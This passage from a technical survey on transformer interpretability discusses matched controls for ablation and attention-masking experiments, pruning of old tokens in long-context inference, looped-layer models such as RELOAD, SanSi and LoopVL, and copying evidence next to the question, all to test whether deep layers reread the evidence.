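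It is harder to say how often this leads to false conclusions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but some interventions produced the expected answer through them. Measuring the altered vector's distance from natural ones was a poor way to detect these cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on activity outside the normal range of individual neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of search that learns which part of the vector to change while avoiding the part known to matter. Ordinary patches therefore seem fairly safe by this test, but the test can miss unusual combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range.

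### What a control has to match

A good control disturbs the model by the same amount in the same place but leaves the suspected route open. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) uses such a control. In its task, the model determines at one text token which part of an image to read, and 16 relay heads carry this pointer to a later colon, where the model produces the answer. When these heads were blocked from reading the text, the model kept its own answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when the same number of random heads from the same layers were blocked. The number and depth of the blocked heads therefore cannot explain the difference.

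The same comparison shows when an intervention is too broad. When Khan and colleagues replaced the outputs of Laya's 80 most important heads with their averages, the share of held-out questions on which the model followed a swapped name fell from 75.0% to 29.4%. Accuracy with the original names also fell, from 90.3% to 41.9%, while replacing the outputs of 80 random heads left it at 85.2%. The important heads evidently do much more than read names, so most of the drop in name-following can't safely count as evidence about names.

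Controls for blocked tokens are harder to match because of the softmax. *WISH* (2026) derives what happens to the remaining weights when a researcher blocks a set of tokens R:

w′(k) = w(k) / (1 − Σ w(j)), with the sum over all tokens j in R

If the evidence has a weight of 0.5 in some head and a relay token has 0.2, blocking the evidence doubles the relay's weight to 0.4. The head then takes more from the relay's copy of the evidence, which can hide the effect of losing the direct link. Random tokens might have a combined weight of only 0.01, and blocking them would raise the other weights by about 1%. Blocking random tokens without harm is therefore a weak control, even if the number of tokens matches, because it hardly changes the head's other weights. The control tokens should have about as much attention weight as the evidence.

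He and colleagues avoid this shift by blocking attention after the softmax, but the remaining weights then sum to less than one and the head's output is incomplete. They also count ungrammatical answers separately, because these can be a sign that an intervention has disrupted the model in general.

To test whether distractor images do harm through their content or through the length they add to the prompt, Huynh and colleagues replaced them with black images of the same size. Across three models, five black images lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while five real distractors lowered it by 13.3, so about three quarters of the loss came from what the images showed.

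Even a well-matched control may not show what a component does. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) switched off single heads in GPT-2 small, chose the five with the largest effect on a copying task and tested them on new examples. Their effect clearly exceeded that of 1,000 random draws of heads, including draws from the same layers. The study also measured their effect on arithmetic, using log-probabilities because the model gets no arithmetic answers right and its accuracy could not fall. The five heads' extra importance for copying over arithmetic was barely distinguishable from that of random heads (p = 0.078), and less so in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). The heads matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks.

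## What happens when deep layers lose the evidence or receive it again

One way to test whether deep layers need to reread the evidence is to remove it from them and see whether accuracy falls. Another is to give the model a second pass over the text and see whether accuracy improves. Engineers have tried both, mostly to reduce the computation that long prompts require or to make small models more accurate.

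### Hiding and freezing the oldest tokens

In *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that tokens in the middle of a prompt absorb the content of earlier tokens over successive layers, so deep layers need not scan the whole prompt again. They built two methods on this idea.

PSAW (progressive sliding attention window) hides the oldest tokens and hides more of them in each higher layer. A few tokens at the very start of the prompt always stay visible. Apart from these, the first position that a token at position t can read in layer ℓ is

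P(ℓ, t) = ⌊ (1 − φ^(α(ℓ − s)/(N − s))) · t ⌋ for ℓ ≥ s

where N is the number of layers, s the layer at which hiding starts, and φ and α set how much disappears. In the main experiments, s is half of N, φ is 0.7 and α is 1. The last token of a 1,000-token prompt in a 32-layer model then loses the oldest 163 positions in layer 24 and the oldest 284 in layer 31. If "red" from the parcel passage is at position 100, it disappears from layer 21 on. At position 400 it stays visible in every layer.

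ETF (early token freezing) stops updating the vectors of a stretch of early tokens, which it chooses using the same formula with its own constants. Later tokens could still attend to the tokens that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze, but the attention code of Gao and colleagues prevents this, so ETF also removes access to the frozen tokens. ETF applies only while the model processes the prompt, whereas PSAW can continue while the model writes its answer.

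Gao and colleagues tested each method alone on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, starting three quarters of the way up the layers. In GSM8K, the model writes out solutions to school mathematics problems, and in CoQA it answers questions about a text during a conversation. The second column follows from the formula.

| Method | Largest share of the prompt affected | GSM8K | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 23.0% | 60.0% |
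| PSAW, φ = 0.5, α = 1 | 50% hidden | 19.0% | 59.3% |
| PSAW, φ = 0.7, α = 1.5 | 41% hidden | 18.0% | 59.4% |
| ETF, first setting | 65% frozen | 18.6% | 59.6% |
| ETF, second setting | 60% frozen | 18.8% | 59.6% |

The mathematics score falls by 4.0 to 4.9 points, about a fifth of the problems the model could solve, while the CoQA score falls by at most 0.7 points. CoQA inputs are about four times as long, so prompt length doesn't explain the difference. A written solution is more fragile than a short answer because one wrong number makes everything after it wrong. PSAW also restricts each new token of the solution. ETF stops restricting tokens once the model starts writing, but the new tokens still read vectors that ETF kept from developing.

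The small loss on CoQA is weaker support for early gathering than it seems. Both methods choose tokens by age, not relevance, so questions whose evidence is in the second half of the prompt hardly test them. An average over all questions could hide a large loss on questions whose evidence is in the first half.

### Long documents under the same cuts

Retrieval from long documents might suffer most, because more of the text lies far from the question. LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions on long texts, partly tests this. Gao and colleagues first ran it with their third method, which lets a generated token reuse the list of important tokens found for a similar earlier token. They then ran it with PSAW and ETF added. The table gives accuracy when the models answer directly.

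| Length of the text | Qwen2.5-7B, third method alone | Qwen2.5-7B, all three | GLM-4.5-Air, third method alone | GLM-4.5-Air, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 32k | 41.6% | 40.5% | 48.3% | 46.6% |
| 32k to 128k | 24.6% | 25.1% | 36.3% | 32.5% |
| over 128k | 23.1% | 25.9% | 39.8% | 40.7% |

Accuracy did not fall on the longest texts. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, accuracy on these texts rose with PSAW and ETF, by 5.5 points for Qwen and 7.4 for GLM. Gao and colleagues suggest that the cuts keep irrelevant text from interfering. Mao and colleagues found something similar when they discarded image tokens halfway through a model's layers.

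These gains may not mean much, because the longest group has only about a hundred questions. Qwen's 2.8-point gain amounts to three questions, and GLM's 0.9-point gain to one.

Qwen also scores at chance on this group (25%, since each question has four options), so its results there can't show a loss of retrieval. The clearest loss is GLM's 3.8-point drop on medium-length texts.

These results therefore provide no evidence that long-context retrieval suffers more than other tasks, but such an effect could easily exist without showing up in them. A sharper test would put the same fact first in the hidden part of a long text and then in the visible part, and compare accuracy.

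The choice among three hiding schedules made little difference to the answers. Direct-answer accuracy on LongBench v2 was 33.2% with PSAW, with a window of constant size, and with a window that shrinks linearly. This was despite PSAW discarding less of the attention weight than the constant window did with the same amount of computation (its shortfall against the best possible selection was 0.009, compared with 0.017).

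### Running the middle of a model four times

Repetition in depth gives a model more layers in which to work on the same text. Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, do this with a method called RELOAD, which runs a block of middle layers several times. In Von, the typed decision model with 28 layers, the block consists of layers 9 to 17, counting from zero. With G for these nine layers, h(0) for the vectors that enter them and K for the number of passes, the update rule is

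h(k+1) = h(k) + (1/K) · ( G(h(k)) − h(k) )

A single pass gives the ordinary model. With four passes, each one moves the vectors a quarter of the way towards the block's output. The passes share their weights, so extra passes add no parameters, but four passes increase the number of layers applied from 28 to 28 + 3 · 9 = 55. Berghaus and colleagues train the model on one, two, three and four passes at once.

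Their main test is StepGame, which describes the positions of objects one statement at a time and asks how two of them relate. Training stories had at most five statements. On stories with six to ten, Von's accuracy rose from 70.6% with a single pass to 85.7% with four. Not every statement in a story matters to the question, and the gain depends on how many the model has to combine:

| Statements needed for the answer | Single pass | Four passes |
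|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 89.8% | 93.1% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 57.8% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 57.3% | 76.6% |
| 6 to 10 | 47.0% | 70.4% |

When the model only has to find one statement, it already succeeds with a single pass, and extra passes add nothing. Extra passes help when it has to combine several statements or ignore irrelevant ones. Adding five irrelevant statements to a story lowered the single-pass model's score by 18.9 points and the looped model's by 4.1.

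The loop helps only if the model is trained with it. Running the single-pass model four times without that training left accuracy on the longer stories at 70.7%. Training the single-pass model with as much computation as the looped one raised accuracy to 74.9%. But a model with separate weights for each extra pass reached 84.3%, with nearly twice as many parameters. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from additional trained layers, whether they reuse the same weights or have their own.

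The order of the layers matters more. Running each layer several times before moving to the next uses the same amount of computation, but on development data it gained only 1.5 points on longer reasoning, while looping the whole block gained 8.7. In the block loop, the output of layer 17 goes back into layer 9, so a result from the later layers can guide a new search in the earlier ones. The view that reading depth varies with the task would predict this for chains of facts.

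### Options that read a finished text

Von also allows a test of who has to read what. Unlike Laya, it lets each option read the question, the story and itself, but not the other options, and the story can't read the options at all. Berghaus and colleagues kept the trained weights fixed and restricted which tokens each pass could update. They measured the effect on StepGame against a model that skips the looped block altogether:

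- Updating only the question and story recovered less than half of the gain.
- Updating only the options recovered none of it.
- Within the story, updating only the statements needed for the answer worked about as well as updating all of them.

The second result is evidence against re-reading as a sufficient explanation. The option tokens could attend to the story in all four passes, but the story's vectors stayed as they were before the loop, and the repeated attention did not help. This evidence is tentative because the layers above the block then receive a mixture of updated and old vectors, which never happened in training.

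In the key experiment, the model made four passes over the question and story, then four over the options. It was as accurate as the ordinary loop, which updates both together. The model can therefore process the options after the text is final. In the two-sentence parcel question, it could first combine "red box" with "cellar" in the text tokens, then carry the result to the option "the cellar".

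The options still need to attend to the story at that point. Blocking their attention to it inside the loop lowered the score by 10 points, whereas blocking attention to the irrelevant statements did not lower it. The options had four passes over the finished text, so the experiment doesn't show that one pass would be enough. All these interventions were performed on one model from one training run.

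In separate experiments on five models, Berghaus and colleagues tried several ways of writing the original vectors from just below the looped block back into the current ones before each pass. Mean accuracy on four test sets changed by between −0.55 and +0.45 points, about as much as it varies between training runs. The looped vectors had moved well away from the originals by then, so the model was not simply keeping an intact copy. Restoring an earlier version of the text apparently made little difference.

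Von's gain therefore seems to come more from further processing of the text than from the options attending to it repeatedly. But this processing consists partly of statements attending to one another, so the evidence tokens do receive attention again, from other evidence tokens whose content has changed in the meantime.

Decoders benefited less from the loop. Three Qwen3 models gained 2.5 to 10 points on the longer stories, and irrelevant statements lowered their scores by 19 to 23 points with or without the loop. Berghaus and colleagues suspect that the causal mask explains the smaller benefit, although the two groups of models also differ in pretraining and input format.

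### Eight loops through a whole model

*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) loops an entire decoder instead of only its middle layers. It starts from Ouro-1.4B, a language model already pretrained to run its 24 layers repeatedly, and trains the model to choose among options after each of up to eight loops. The output of one loop is the input of the next, and the model does not receive the original token vectors again.

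Accuracy on about 10,000 questions was 72.0% after eight loops. SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same shape with the same training data, reached 58.4%, and so did SanSi after one loop. The advantage over SmolLM2 varied with the task:

| Type of question | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| classification | 3.1 |
| sentence pairs | 14.2 |
| multi-step reasoning | 15.1 |
| long documents | 16.7 |
| knowledge | 17.6 |

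Extra layers help slightly more on knowledge questions, which have no supporting document, than on long documents. They evidently help for reasons other than re-reading, and the same reasons may account for much of the gain on long documents. That gain therefore doesn't by itself show that the model goes back to the text and finds what it missed.

Most of the improvement comes early. The second loop adds 8.5 points, the third 3.5 and the fourth 1.2, while the last four together add 0.4. After the first loop, 56.7% of answers never change, and 89.1% have settled by the fourth. Later changes are about as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Running the model for sixteen loops, twice as many as in training, lowered accuracy to 70.1%, so more chances to return to the text do not necessarily help.

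Gan and colleagues also tested the model on 382 questions that lacked the decisive evidence, so it should have spread its probability evenly. It answered 27.1% of them confidently after one loop and 17.5% after eight. In one case, a rental policy had an age limit but the applicant's age was missing. The probability of "yes" fell from 0.97 after the first loop to 0.58 after the eighth. Additional loops therefore make the answer depend more on what the text contains. Either re-reading the text or making better use of information already gathered could produce this effect.

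The other result comes from chains of statements in which each person says that another lies or tells the truth. SanSi was trained on chains of up to eight steps. With one loop, it was at least 75% accurate at every length up to three steps. With two loops this limit rose to six steps, and with four it rose to eleven. Each loop may use the previous loop's result to select the next statement, or the model may collect all the statements in the first loop and only combine them in later ones. Blocking attention to the statements from the second loop onward would distinguish these explanations.

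Gan and colleagues got no gain from adding loops to SmolLM2, which was not pretrained with loops, while RELOAD succeeded with conventionally pretrained models. Berghaus and colleagues attribute the difference to the update rule, at least in Von, where their gradual update worked and a gated alternative did not.

### A second look at an image

Images make it easier to see where repeated layers attend. In *LoopVL*, Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model of about one billion parameters with two stacks of 16 layers, L and H. The model runs the stacks in the order L, L, L, H, then repeats the cycle once, for a total of 128 layer applications. At the start of each cycle, it adds the original image vectors back in at the image positions.

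Attention over the image becomes sharply more concentrated when the second cycle begins. Qian and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all image tokens receive equal weight and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of it. On 32 examples, the average rose from 0.405 in the last layer of the first cycle to 0.858 in the first layer of the second. The jump also appeared in a version trained without adding the image vectors back in.

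Across eight selected examples, some image tokens in the top H layer moved from the lower half of the ranking at the end of one cycle to the top quarter at the end of a later one. Attention to the relevant region increased when the question was about a colour or the number of cyan squares.

Qian and colleagues note that tokens that receive concentrated attention don't necessarily affect the answer, that their eight chosen cases can't show how common the shift is, and that a few tokens can rise in the ranking without the whole region receiving more weight. They also caution that the shift doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy. The Gini coefficient, like other relative measures, doesn't measure how much of the total attention the image receives.

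In a more informative intervention, Qian and colleagues kept the image vectors fixed during the second cycle but let the other tokens continue attending to them. Accuracy fell on all four benchmarks. A version trained from the start under a similar restriction also scored below the normal model, so unfamiliarity with the fixed vectors doesn't fully explain the drop. As in Von, access to a fixed representation of the evidence is less useful than access to one that the model keeps updating.

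The comparison with ordinary models also resembles the RELOAD results. A deeper model without loops, with 78 layers and roughly four times as many parameters as LoopVL, performed nearly the same. It scored 61.3% on the general benchmark MMStar and 75.2% on questions about charts, compared with 63.5% and 74.5% for LoopVL.

### Copying the evidence next to the question

A system can also repeat the evidence as text. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ReContext*, do so without changing or training the model. The procedure has four steps:

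1. The model reads the full context and the question.
2. For each context token, the system adds up the attention it receives from the last few tokens of the prompt, in selected heads.
3. It takes the highest-scoring tokens and copies the sentences that contain them into the prompt, between the context and the question.
4. It repeats the selection with the longer prompt for a small, fixed number of rounds, adding new sentences each time, and the model then answers.

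The original context stays in place throughout. For the two-sentence parcel question, the first round might copy "The parcel is in the red box", and that sentence could then direct attention to "The red box is in the cellar" in the second.

Zhao and colleagues tested three models on eight datasets with contexts of 128,000 tokens. Average accuracy rose from 24% to 30%. Averaged by model, accuracy rose from 13% to 22% for Qwen3-4B, from 29% to 33% for Qwen3-8B and from 31% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B, the weakest model, gained the most, and its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 4% to 30%.

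They also ran competing methods on the same datasets. The averages over all models and datasets are as follows:

| Treatment of the evidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ordinary prompt | 24% |
| sharper attention to relevant tokens | 23% |
| attention rescaled while the model writes | 25% |
| compressed context | 22% |
| evidence retrieved from an external memory | 25% |
| evidence copied next to the question | 30% |

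Increasing existing tokens' attention to the evidence helped little or not at all, while adding new tokens with the same content helped more. The methods also differ in how they select evidence, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding tokens. Still, the weak result for compression suggests that the benefit of copying doesn't come from shorter text.

In a decoder, the tokens of an original sentence can't attend to anything after them, but the tokens of its copy follow the entire context and can attend to all of it. The copy is also close to the question and gives later tokens a second place to read the evidence. Any of these effects could produce the gain, and they are simpler than reactivating a memory, which is how Zhao and colleagues describe replay. Copying random sentences of the same length would at least show how much of the gain depends on which sentences are copied.

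### Later layers and later tokens

RELOAD, SanSi and LoopVL send the same token positions through more layers, while ReContext sends new positions through the same layers. Both approaches give the model the evidence again, but only the first approach bears directly on whether deep layers revisit it.

Suppose a model reads evidence only in layers 12 to 18. While it produces one token, layers 19 and up don't read the passage again. But the computation for the next token starts at the first layer and passes through layers 12 to 18, where the model can reread the passage. A model that writes a hundred tokens therefore has a hundred chances to read the evidence, all of them in layers 12 to 18.

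Each written token also changes what the model can search for when it processes later tokens. If the model writes "The parcel is in the red box", the words "red box" become part of its input, and its lower layers can use them at the next token to search for the box's location. The model then no longer has to find both the box and its location in a single pass, so accurate answers after written reasoning are little help in determining how late in the network evidence can arrive.

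The benefit of writing out reasoning also varies widely. On LongBench v2, with no tokens hidden, reasoning before the answer raised GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy from 40.6% to 46.5% but left Qwen2.5-7B's almost unchanged, going from 31.6% to 31.8%. Qian and colleagues found that written reasoning left LoopVL's results on mathematics and reasoning similar or slightly better, but tended to lower its accuracy on questions with short, direct answers. These scores don't show whether the models read the evidence again while writing the additional tokens or only continued from what they had already written.

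Context masking can separate the two kinds of revisiting, by later tokens and by later layers. One run would block the written tokens' attention to the evidence only in layers above the main reading window, and another would block it in every layer. Both blocks would also have to cover copies of the evidence in the question and options. If only the second block harms the answer, later tokens return to the evidence but later layers don't. If the first block also harms it, the deep layers read the evidence too.
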